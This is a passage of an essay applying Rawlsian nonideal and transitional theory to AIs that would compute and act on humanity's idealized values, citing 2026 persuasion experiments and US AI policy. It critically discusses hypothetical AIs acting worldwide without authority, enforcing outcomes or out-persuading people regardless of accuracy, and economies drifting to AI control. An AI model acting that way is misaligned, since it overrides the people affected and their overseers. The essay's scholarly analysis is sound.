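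The AI might also know a lot about institutions, and it could easily search through 59,049 combinations, which no committee could do. The harder problem is the lack of evidence, since its data would come only from societies that have existed. The best argument that an AI could overcome this is that engineers can predict how a new bridge will behave from general laws of physics. An AI that understood psychology and economics well enough might likewise predict how an untried society would work. But the members of that society would respond to each other's plans and invent new technology, including new AI systems, so the AI would also have to predict what its successors would do. The simulated panels on the South Korean reactors could not even reproduce the result of a three-day discussion. An AI is more likely to extend the range of reforms that people can judge, for example by designing better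 trials, than to let them judge every possible society.

Some doubt about values may also remain. In a November 2026 article in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". He relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative choice, such as having a first child, which people cannot fully understand until it has changed them. An AI could describe what someone would think afterwards, but that person would still have to decide whether to become someone who thinks that way.

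Torges also considers what happens when an AI tells people its predictions about their own choices. Sometimes any of several predictions would come true if people heard it. If a man would become cynical if told he will be cynical, and generous if told he will be generous, the AI decides which he becomes by choosing what to tell him. A society guided by a computed ideal could have the same problem. If an AI announced that humanity would come to value exploration over comfort, people might start to value exploration because of the announcement, and later surveys would seem to confirm the prediction.

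### Viatopia

William MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) suggests aiming for an intermediate state of society, which he calls viatopia, that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill rejects utopianism because later generations have found most utopias appalling. He also rejects "protopianism", or solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because the arrival of superintelligence may bring many huge problems at once. For example, people will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for better judgement.

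*The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes a risk that people might miss if they solve one problem at a time. If companies work better without human managers, each owner has a reason to put AI in charge. If they all do so, the economy may come to serve machines more than people, even though no owner made an obvious mistake. This is a good reason to look further ahead than the next problem, but people can try to avoid such an economy without knowing what a perfect one would be.

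MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want. He thinks societies have similar goods, including scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible and organizing discussion so that better arguments win. He presents the whole list as provisional. The long reflection is one version of viatopia.

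Viatopia is close to Barrett's proposal and has a similar weakness, since scientific knowledge also helps a government that wants to stop everyone else from steering. MacAskill proposes making the arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. But stability reduces the options viatopia is supposed to preserve, and the people who design the stable parts make some lasting decisions at the start. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, lists further questions, such as how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, and when to make major decisions. Supporters of viatopia could disagree about these as much as Rawls's followers do about health care.

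Keeping options open may also require institutions very different from any we have. The economist Robin Hanson, in an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that many small choices can add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. If he is right, a very long reflection also lies on the other side of a valley. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that something like a long reflection could be short, because AI could do a great deal of thinking quickly. This is a good answer for questions that AI can research on people's behalf, but it is less convincing if Torges is right that people need time to live through some changes of outlook.

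### Ideals for governing AI

Other writers think AI policy needs more ideals. In his 2018 research agenda for AI governance, Allan Dafoe identified a field called *AI ideal governance*, the study of what institutions and norms should eventually govern AI. A researcher in this field might ask what a company committed to safety would write into its constitution, instead of starting with the incentives companies have now.

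A post on the Effective Altruism Forum defends this work against the objection that ideals do not help people act. In one example, people choose between a future where AI takes over only dull jobs and one where it takes over all work. Those who prefer the first might develop AI that works alongside people, while those who prefer the second might support a universal basic income. The post concedes that any detailed prediction about AI will be at least a little wrong, and recommends goals that people could reach by several routes.

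Choosing goals that can be reached by several routes answers the moving target objection better than promising to revise the ideal, because a change in technology may block one route and leave the others open. This approach also favours modest goals, such as peace between the countries that build AI, which look more like MacAskill's primary goods than a plan for a perfect society. The choice about work is less distant than it sounds, since governments have already run basic income trials. Dafoe's field therefore seems most useful where its ideals are close enough to test.

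### Giving up a sure gain

A society has to give up a sure gain only if taking it would block the way to something better. If people can climb to 7 this year and cross the valley later on the same terms, they should climb now.

Suppose a company offers to run all of a country's hospitals with AI, which would save thousands of lives a year, but only under a permanent contract. Another AI, which computes idealized values, reports that people would eventually want doctors and patients to run the hospitals together, which the contract forbids. The government should first ask for a ten-year contract, which would provide most of the benefit and still allow doctors and patients to take over later. If the company refuses, the government has to choose between the sure gain in lives saved and keeping the ideal possible.

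The AI's report alone would not justify turning the company down. The government would have a better case if several versions of the computation agreed, if doctors and patients had already run a few hospitals well, and if it could accept a similar offer later. With that fallback, a mistake might leave the country at 6 instead of 3, so the government would need to be only one-third sure of the ideal.

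The government might also refuse the contract without relying on the ideal, because a permanent contract would prevent it from correcting mistakes that nobody has foreseen. It would then have to judge that being able to correct mistakes is worth more than the lives the contract would save. That is hard to estimate, but it does not require knowing how the perfect hospital works. On either ground, refusing means that patients who would have lived under the contract will die, and even if the expected future benefits are greater, that does not show that the government may let them die for those benefits.

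## What may be done on the way to a computed ideal

*Transitional theory* is the part of nonideal theory that asks which steps a society may take toward an ideal. It covers whether a government may refuse the permanent hospital contract if patients would die as a result. People who want an AI to act on idealized values must also ask which steps are permissible, because they would have to give someone great power before anyone knew whether the result was good.

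### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls wrote about transition mainly in his work on relations between countries. In "The Law of Peoples", a 1993 essay reprinted in *Global Justice* and expanded into a book in 1999, he describes nonideal theory as a search for steps, usually gradual, toward a world of just or at least decent societies. Some countries fall short because their rulers refuse to follow reasonable rules, and others because poverty or history makes good institutions hard to build. Fuller (2011), in *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice*, studies the second group and complains that Rawls offers them little guidance beyond requiring that a policy be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

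Suppose a government wants to end child labour. Jailing factory owners without trial might work, but it would be impermissible. A complete ban would be permissible, but parliament will not pass it. Parliament would pass a ban without inspectors, which would have no effect. A ban on the most dangerous work, with inspectors and free school meals, might be permissible, politically possible and effective.

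Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, explains how Simmons develops these conditions. Simmons thinks moral philosophers can judge what is permissible, but that economists, political scientists and psychologists are needed to judge what is possible and effective. He counts a policy as effective only if it is likely to succeed as part of a strategy for removing all of a society's injustices, so relieving one of them is not enough. If the factory owners offered to pay for the school meals in return for permanent control of the schools, accepting would feed the children but might still fail Simmons's test.

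### The gravest injustice first

Simmons also takes from Rawls the rule that people should deal with more grievous injustices before less grievous ones. Rawls puts basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, so jailing a government's critics is a more grievous injustice than giving their children worse schools. He allows that meeting people's basic needs may come before even these liberties.

This priority can conflict with the long-term goal. Suppose a military government holds 1,000 political prisoners and offers to free them all tomorrow if the constitution gives the army a permanent veto over new laws. Opposition leaders think they could instead get free elections within five years, but most of the prisoners would stay in jail until then. Accepting the offer would end the gravest injustice soonest. But the veto would permanently block the way to justice, so on Simmons's view the leaders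 might have to refuse.

The requirement of permissibility is supposed to protect people like the prisoners. According to Hendrix, it rules out policies that infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too profoundly, but neither Rawls nor Simmons says precisely what that means. Five more years in jail is a profound harm. But the army keeps the prisoners in jail, and refusing a bad bargain is not the same as jailing someone. The leaders should at least ask the prisoners, some of whom may have gone to jail for the sake of free elections.

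Hendrix accepts that ideal theory is logically prior but doubts that people should work out the ideal before they act. He compares three views of what stands in the way of justice. In the first, which he takes from John Stuart Mill, the main obstacle is unexamined custom. In the second, from Marx, it is the way a society organizes its economy. In the third, from Michel Foucault, institutions and accepted knowledge support each other, so even philosophers have reason to mistrust their own picture of justice. Hendrix therefore suggests starting with injustices that people already know how to reduce.

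Which of these views is right matters for a computed ideal. If custom is the main obstacle, an AI could do a lot of good by supplying facts and arguments. If the economy is, owners will resist the AI's conclusions however well it explains them. And if Foucault is right, the AI has learned from records that existing institutions produced, so its ideal may be biased toward those institutions.

### Duties to widen what is possible

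In *Justice and Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert distinguishes hard limits on what is possible, such as the laws of physics, from soft ones, such as habits and political institutions, which people can change. When a demanding principle of justice conflicts with a soft limit, he thinks people have *dynamic duties* to increase their ability to fulfil the principle later, rather than give up the principle or ignore the limit. For example, a country without trained judges cannot give everyone a fair trial this year, but it can open a law school.

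Fuller quotes Gilabert's remark that feasibility is "a moving target", because leaders sometimes succeed with projects that most people had dismissed. Theorists can err by treating too much of the present as fixed, which Gilabert calls "conservative narrowness", or by treating so little of it as fixed that they recommend fantasies.

No existing institution could authorize an AI to act on behalf of everyone it would affect. This is a soft limit, so on Gilabert's view people who favour computed reflection have a reason to help build such an institution. But a duty to increase someone's power can be dangerous. A law school mostly gives a country the power to hold trials, whereas a company whose AI could carry out humanity's idealized values could probably use it for almost anything else. It would be safer to set up an institution with the power to refuse permission before anyone has such an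 AI.

### Whether the ideal settles the means

Some philosophers use the ideal to judge how people may fight injustice. In the simplest version of this view, means should resemble the end, so a movement for democracy should let its own members vote. Barrett points out that resemblance is a poor guide, because an ideal society would be peaceful but people may sometimes fight a despot. Defenders can reply that the means only have to respect the values behind the ideal. But then those values determine what is permissible, and the ideal is redundant again.

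A subtler argument is that people may use more disruptive means against more severe injustice, and that injustice is more severe the further a society is from the ideal. Barrett tests this by comparing two ways the distance could grow. In one, people discover something terrible about their society, such as slavery. In the other, they discover nothing new about it but adopt a loftier ideal. They once thought that people's prospects should depend only on their talents and choices, but now think that talent is luck, so only choices should count.

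Discovering slavery might well justify violent resistance. It is hard to believe that a change of mind about talent could do so if every concrete injustice and the likely effects of each strategy stay the same. Yet both put the society further from the ideal, so the severity of its injustice cannot simply be its distance from the ideal. If people had rated their society's injustice at 7 and their old ideal at 0, they could keep the 7 and re-rate the old ideal at 1.

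Many people nevertheless think that violence is wrong in a nearly just society. Barrett explains this without appealing to the ideal. Rawls's nearly just society has elections, free speech and the rule of law, so peaceful protest can work there, and violence is unnecessary and likely to do more harm than good. Someone who rejected Rawls's whole theory of justice could agree.

Barrett calls his argument tentative, and his example involves two closely related ideals. But a woman who gave up a libertarian ideal for an egalitarian one might see ordinary wages as exploitation, and so change her mind about what workers may do. Barrett accepts that an ideal can matter indirectly, by changing what people regard as unjust now.

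The test would help people respond to an AI that computes idealized values. If the AI reports that caged chimpanzees suffer far more than anyone thought, this is news about the present and may justify urgent action. But if it reports only that the best possible future is much better than anyone imagined, this doesn't make present injustices more severe.

However, the builders of the AI could also argue that a better future would justify harsh means, since whether such means are proportionate depends partly on how much good they would achieve. Barrett's test does not address this argument, because it holds the effects of each strategy fixed. The builders would still have to show that the harsh means were necessary and would probably work, which is difficult when so much about the goal is uncertain.

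### Who may authorize the system

The table shows how the three conditions apply to four ways of using a computation of idealized values. All four are hypothetical, because nobody has an AI that can reliably produce such a computation.

| Use | Morally permissible? | Politically possible? | Likely to bring people closer to the ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes the result and the reasons for it | Yes, if it protects people's privacy and admits its doubts | Yes | Only if people consider the reasons |
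| A legislature debates the result and adopts parts of it | Yes, within constitutional limits | In some countries | Perhaps, since later legislatures can repeal mistakes |
| A company lets the AI act on the result worldwide | No, because the people affected have not given it authority | Only if no government stops it | Doubtful, since few people could correct it |
| Many countries jointly authorize the AI to act | Perhaps, if people can object and countries can withdraw | Not at present | More likely than if one company acts, but only if the result is right |

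A company would not gain authority over people by being right about what they would value, any more than Estlund's experts become bosses by being right. Rawls's 1993 essay suggests a minimum standard, though he was writing about governments. He accepts some undemocratic societies as members in good standing of the international community if they meet several requirements. One is that officials listen to dissent and reply conscientiously. They may not refuse to listen because they think the dissenters are incompetent. The builders of an AI that acts on idealized values would always be tempted to refuse on that ground, because everyone who objects has, by definition, not yet done the reflecting.

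A legislature could give a company public permission. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that an AI company worth $1 billion or more should need Congress's approval to operate. Companies would also have to renew their charters every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and Congress could not authorize an AI to reorganize the lives of people in other countries.

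A company or government might say it must proceed alone because a less careful rival will otherwise build a worse AI first. This would be a serious argument if it were true and nobody could stop the rival any other way. However, every competitor can make the same argument, and some will be wrong. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of mistakenly concluding that they must launch their own system. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will launch by mistake.

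Gilabert argues that conscientious people can fight global poverty on their own, even if their compatriots do not do their share. They do this at their own expense, whereas a company that launched the AI would impose the risk on everybody. A company acting alone can still delay its own system, publish its computation, and campaign for rules that would also bind its rivals.

### Values that people do not yet hold

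Laws often bind people to values they do not hold. A factory owner who sees nothing wrong with child labour still has to obey the ban. But he can hear the reasons for it, vote against it and campaign for its repeal.

Suppose an AI closes animal farms because it predicts that people would come to care more about animals. If it can point to evidence that the animals are in pain, farmers can examine and dispute it. That evidence supports closing the farms whether or not the prediction is correct. If the AI has no reasons that farmers could assess now, the prediction is its only justification, and farmers have almost nothing to dispute.

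The builders might answer that the farmers would approve afterwards, just as many adults are glad that their parents made them go to school even though they hated it at the time. Their approval is good evidence about school, because generations of people have gone through it and anyone can ask them. Nobody has gone through ideal reflection, so the farmers' approval is only another of the AI's predictions, and it cannot be a reason to trust the AI's predictions about what people would value.

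The builders could wait to see whether people actually approve, but whether later approval is a good standard depends on how people came to give it. Rawls's two believers, for example, would each have been sincere in their new faith after a forced conversion. The people who lost most may also be unable to say whether they approve. If a policy affects 100 people, 20 die before it is complete, and 72 of the other 80 approve, then 90% of the survivors approve but only 72% of everyone affected.

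### What is owed to those who lose

Fuller lists several burdens of transition that ideal theorists can ignore. A society has to pay for new institutions before anyone benefits from them, and people have to change habits and expectations they formed under the old ones. Fuller wants reformers to compare how different routes to the same goal distribute these burdens, and she argues for using a nonideal version of Rawls's "worst-off representative person" to choose among the routes.

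Suppose closing the farms at once would cost farm workers most of their income, while closing them over 15 years would cost the workers little but cost every taxpayer $50 a year. A reformer who puts the worst-off people first would choose the slower route. But if the AI is right about animals, 15 more years of farming would harm them much more than unemployment would harm the workers. Reformers cannot apply this rule until they decide whether animals count, which is part of what people disagree about.

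The farmers may be owed compensation, and the AI could badly underestimate it. A farmer's idealized self might not want to farm, and judged by his idealized values he would then lose nothing when his farm closes. At a minimum, the AI should measure the loss by his current values. He is also owed notice and a chance to object, since he built the farm under laws that nearly everyone accepted.

Nobody can compensate the patients who die because the government refused the hospital contract. The government owes them a justification based on values people already hold, for example that a contract no later government can end is dangerous. It also owes them a serious effort to save them in other ways, such as funding ordinary hospitals with the money it would have paid the company.

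### Restraints on developers in December 2026

In the United States, the main federal restraint on companies building the most advanced AI is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

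Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force has since told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle, partly because Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the AI industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' seats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate,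 so Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Some states already have binding laws. Tam's *United States* describes a California law that, since January 2026, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

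The accord's four layers address whether a company's safeguards work, but they would not require the company to ask permission before giving a well-guarded AI the goal of acting on idealized values. A proposal in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so a regulator could at least refuse. Lawmakers would probably have to instruct the regulator to consider whose values the AI will act on and who agreed to this, as well as whether the AI is dangerous.

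## Whether people could accept the result for the right reasons

Even if regulators approved an AI that worked out idealized values correctly and acted on them, people might obey the result only because they could not resist it. Such an arrangement would lack the kind of stability Rawls wanted, which he called *stability for the right reasons*. A society has it when its members uphold its arrangements from their own sense of justice rather than from fear, habit or a balance of power.

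### Why Rawls revised his account

In Part III of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks whether people who grew up under his principles would want to keep them. He argues that children whose parents love them come to love them in return, and feel guilty when they let them down. Later they join schools, teams and workplaces, and if the other members do their share, they want to do theirs. Eventually they see that just institutions have benefited them and the people they care about, and they become attached to the principles themselves.

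A woman with this sense of justice may still wonder whether it is good for her, since acting on it sometimes makes her lose money or power. Following Kant, Rawls answered that acting justly expresses our nature as free and equal rational beings, and that we have reason to want this more than the gains from cheating.

Rawls later decided that his Kantian account of why it is good to live by his principles would fail in the society he had described. That society protects freedom of thought, so some of its members will believe that the purpose of life is to serve God, and others that it is to enjoy oneself. They may accept his principles and still reject the Kantian account. Only a government that used force could keep everyone committed to one such account.

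In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls traces this disagreement to the *burdens of judgement*, the reasons why people who think carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions. Evidence is complex, concepts are vague in hard cases, and people who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because their experiences of life differ. There are often strong moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value.

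### A truce and a consensus

If free people will always disagree about how to live, their society might rest on a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side accepts because it cannot currently do better. Suppose two armed sects tolerate each other because neither could win a war. If one grows from half the population to 80%, its leaders lose that reason to keep the peace.

In an *overlapping consensus*, each group supports the arrangement for its own moral reasons, and keeps supporting it even when the group becomes strong enough to overturn it. One citizen may support toleration because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and another because he values individuality. Rawls thinks a truce can grow into such a consensus, because people who have lived under tolerant institutions often come to value them, and most people's religious or philosophical views are loose enough to allow this.

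Habermas asked in 1995 what the consensus adds. If Rawls's principles are already justified, citizens' acceptance of them seems to show only that the principles will keep the peace. Rawls replied by distinguishing three stages of justification. *Pro tanto* justification uses only political values, such as equal freedom, and is provisional because a citizen's other values might outweigh them. In *full* justification, each citizen works out whether the principles fit with everything else she believes. *Public* justification occurs when all reasonable citizens have done this and take into account that the others have too. They do not have to examine each other's religious reasons.

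Scholars disagree about how far acceptance for the right reasons depends on actual people. Yalcin (2015) argues in *A defence of public reason* that an overlapping consensus shows only that each citizen could accept the demands of justice, not how actual citizens remain loyal. On that reading, an AI might work out whether a consensus is possible. Besch argues in *Patterns of Justification* that one role of public justification is to give actual reasonable citizens a full say, which a calculation cannot give them.

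Other critics think Rawls asks for too much. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that careful people also disagree about justice, so the burdens of judgement should make agreement on principles as unlikely as agreement on religion. Rawls came to accept that citizens might share only a family of liberal views. Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear" relies only on a common determination to prevent cruelty.

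The consensus may also be fragile. If a believer supports toleration because of her faith, a change in her church's teaching could end her support. Rawls would then no longer count her doctrine as reasonable, since he calls a view reasonable only if the people who hold it offer others fair terms and accept the burdens of judgement. Forst thinks, in *Political Liberalism*, that this restriction gives the theory a moral core that does not depend on what people happen to believe. But the restriction also makes agreement easier to find by leaving out many of those who disagree.

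### Agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes looking for agreement on particular results instead of principles. He calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Berg's *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019) gives the example of people who agree to protect endangered species, some for human benefit and others for the animals' sake. Judges make such agreements when they decide a case the same way for different reasons.

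Sunstein gives four advantages: not everything is at stake in each dispute, people can respect one another more easily, those who lose a decision do not see their whole outlook declared invalid, and people can change a rule later. When a conflict is deep, Rawls recommends moving to more abstract ideas, and Sunstein to more concrete ones.

Berg cites polls in which Americans supported many features of President Obama's health care law more than the law itself, perhaps because its name reminded them of a political party. Similarly, people might accept a policy until they learn that an AI computed it, or accept it only because an AI computed it.

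But agreement on results has limits. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896 and rejected it for schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Choosing between these decisions seems to require a view about equality. Berg suggests that people can sometimes do without one, for example by pointing out that separate facilities were never equal in practice, but accepts that some questions need theory.

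People who agree on a result may also stop agreeing when circumstances change. Suppose an AI reports that people would want to end animal farming. A Buddhist accepts this because farming causes animals pain, and an engineer accepts it because farming causes emissions. If somebody finds a way to farm animals without emissions, the engineer may want to allow it again.

Agreeing on principles does not guarantee agreement about cases either. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial portion of the judgements developers use to train AI, the stated principles conflict or do not favour either answer. Somebody then has to interpret them.

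### Four ways a computed outcome could last

Rawls's idea suggests testing a computed outcome by asking whether people would uphold it from their own convictions if they learned what it was and how the AI had reached it. They need to know how the AI reached it because people have not given informed support to an arrangement that survives only while they misunderstand its origin.

Suppose governments closed the animal farms 30 years ago on the AI's advice, and 85% of people now approve. The table lists four possible explanations for this approval and a way to tell them apart.

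| What keeps the farms closed | How it works | What would probably happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by the AI | The AI finds illegal farms and shuts them | People reopen farms once it stops looking |
| Habit | Few people remember eating meat | Support falls when people seriously consider the alternative |
| Persuasion | The AI talks to doubters until they agree | Support fades, or an equally skilful AI reverses it |
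| Reasons people can examine | People know the evidence that animals suffer and can check it | Support falls if the evidence turns out to be wrong |

People's actual support for the outcome would usually have mixed sources. Most laws need some enforcement, and Rawls's account of the sense of justice begins with upbringing. People can acquire a belief as children and later find good reasons for it. The outcome passes the test if enough people would still uphold it after examining the reasons for it, without the AI forcing or constantly encouraging them.

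*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list, which includes coercion, self-interest and inertia. It adds perceived legitimacy, as when people accept a judge's unwelcome ruling because they consider the process valid. Such legitimacy could count as a reason people can examine, if they understand the process. But few people could check a simulation of centuries of reflection the way they can follow a trial.

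### What an AI can talk people into

People who argue with an AI about its result may find it hard to tell good reasons from skilful persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader without being told whether it was an AI or a human, and then rated the policy again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, compared with a non-political chat.

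| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

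The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

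In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Again compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, and the survey detected no effect on a new donation. One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep the farms closed for 30 years. But an AI that governed people could talk to them every week, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The participants were also paid and talked to strangers by text, so these results may not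 apply to a voter who can walk away or ask a friend.

Later approval is evidence that an outcome is right only if people would be less likely to approve of a wrong one. Suppose an outcome is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and that people would come to approve of 90% of right outcomes and 30% of wrong ones. Their approval then raises the chance that the outcome is right from 50% to 75%. If an AI could talk them into approving of 80% of wrong outcomes instead of 30%, their approval would raise the chance only to 53%.

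An AI can persuade people by giving them good reasons, since the AI in these experiments persuaded people mainly with information, some of it true and useful. An AI could also explain its result in short messages and give people time to check them. This would remove its advantage over a skilled debater, but people might still believe it when it is wrong, as they might believe a skilled debater.

### An outcome that people would reject

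An advocate of computed reflection could object that the test favours present prejudice. Berg notes that Americans in the 1990s probably could not have agreed that an ideal society would include same-sex marriage. If an AI had told them then that they would come to support it, most might have rejected a correct answer. Computing idealized values is meant to find such answers before people reach them on their own.

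Unpopular outcomes can be correct, so this objection is partly right. But Rawls's question in Part III is about people who have lived under an arrangement, so an outcome that people reject today could pass his test once they have lived under it. Berg also thinks that Americans might have agreed on civil unions, which could have served as a step toward marriage. An AI that knew which outcome to aim for could suggest similar steps, and people could judge each one from experience before taking the next.

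Slavery seems an even clearer case of a wrong that people accepted. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that what a society considers appropriate may be abhorrent. But slavery was widely accepted only if we leave out the views of the slaves, and a test that counts everyone affected would have rejected it.

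The objection is more serious for animals, which cannot accept or reject an outcome. If people would uphold animal farming from their own convictions, it could pass the test no matter how much the animals suffered. So whether an outcome passes the test doesn't settle whether it is right. Even when an outcome is right, the advocate has to answer Estlund's question about what makes anyone boss.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

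Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that designers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing moral theory is entirely true. He also argues that even if we became very confident in one, we could not expect to convince everybody else with evidence and reason. Building it into a powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on them, which he calls a form of domination.

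Gabriel wrote this in 2020, before AI systems could out-argue champion debaters. A company that was sure it knew the truth might now be able to convince far more people of it. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the AI's claims made little difference to how persuasive they were, so convincing people would not show that they had recognized the truth.

Gabriel considers two alternatives to choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance. One is to combine people's views, by voting or other methods. The other is to find a global overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

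Gabriel also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including transparency and fairness. The meanings of these words varied between documents, and few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus. He adds that people would have to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice, which is close to the test for a computed outcome.

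*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such a consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, because people have a right to influence these matters and nobody has a monopoly on the truth. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoff Keeling, goes further and argues that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. He thinks it is not enough for an AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard justifies the AI's actions to the other people they affect.

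CEV's defenders could call their procedure fair because it counts everyone's extrapolated wishes, but nobody can argue with the result before the AI acts. Current training methods have a similar problem. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions, and finds that none of them gives an AI enough justification or political legitimacy for its answers to controversial moral questions.

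### Whether reasoning converges

Leibo and colleagues question an assumption they find in much writing on alignment, that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think AI safety could likewise drop the assumption and treat disagreement as permanent.

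They cite research in which disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They think a society holds together because it has ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Their 2024 paper adds that communities differ in which arguments they accept. Many distrust long chains of hypothetical reasoning, partly because a biased reasoner can easily hide a mistake in one. An AI that supported its conclusion with centuries of simulated thought would be giving these communities the kind of argument they distrust.

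The research on persistent disagreement concerns people whose conditions had improved a little, so it does not show what would happen under ideal conditions. Rawls's burdens of judgement give a better idea of what an AI could change. The AI could organize complex evidence and point out where two people are using a word differently, but it could not give a farmer and a monk the same life without changing who they are, or make room in one society for every value. So some disagreement would probably remain. CEV allows for this, but the more disagreement remains, the less the AI can do.

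Leibo and colleagues propose that different communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, and that many overlapping authorities govern these systems. The proposal suits a world in which people will not agree, and it avoids giving one computation power over everyone. It is weaker where a single decision binds everybody, such as whether to settle other planets, and where a community's norms harm its own members. The 2024 paper concedes that shared norms can stabilize discrimination. Outsiders who object to such norms need a standard other than what the community accepts.

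### What would count as passing

Researchers could begin to test a computed outcome before anyone acts on it by publishing the result, the method and the main reasons, and asking large groups with different religions, politics and occupations to examine them with independent critics. Average approval would not be enough, because it can hide low approval within a minority. If 92% of the majority approve but only 22% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population do, overall approval is still 85%.

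To test whether people accept the result for good reasons or only because the AI is persuasive, the researchers could also invent a decoy, a plausible result that the AI did not reach. They would warn all participants that the result they see might be a decoy, and have the AI argue equally hard for the real result in some groups and the decoy in others. If 80% endorsed the real result and 78% endorsed the decoy, we would learn almost nothing from their endorsement. We would learn much more if only 35% endorsed the decoy. The researchers should ask participants again a year later, when most of the effect of a single conversation would probably have worn off.

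They could also truthfully tell participants about an error in the evidence. People who hold a view because of that evidence should become less sure of it, while people who just went along with the view might not change their minds.

If a government adopted the AI's result as law, it could let the law expire after ten years unless voters renewed it, and keep the AI out of the renewal campaign. The result would pass the test if people from each of the main outlooks voted to renew the law, knew how the AI had reached the result, and could give reasons for supporting it that would still apply if power changed hands. Rawls does not require everyone to agree, because some people reject fair terms. But the company that built the AI should not decide who those people are, since it could make any result pass by calling everyone who objects unreasonable.
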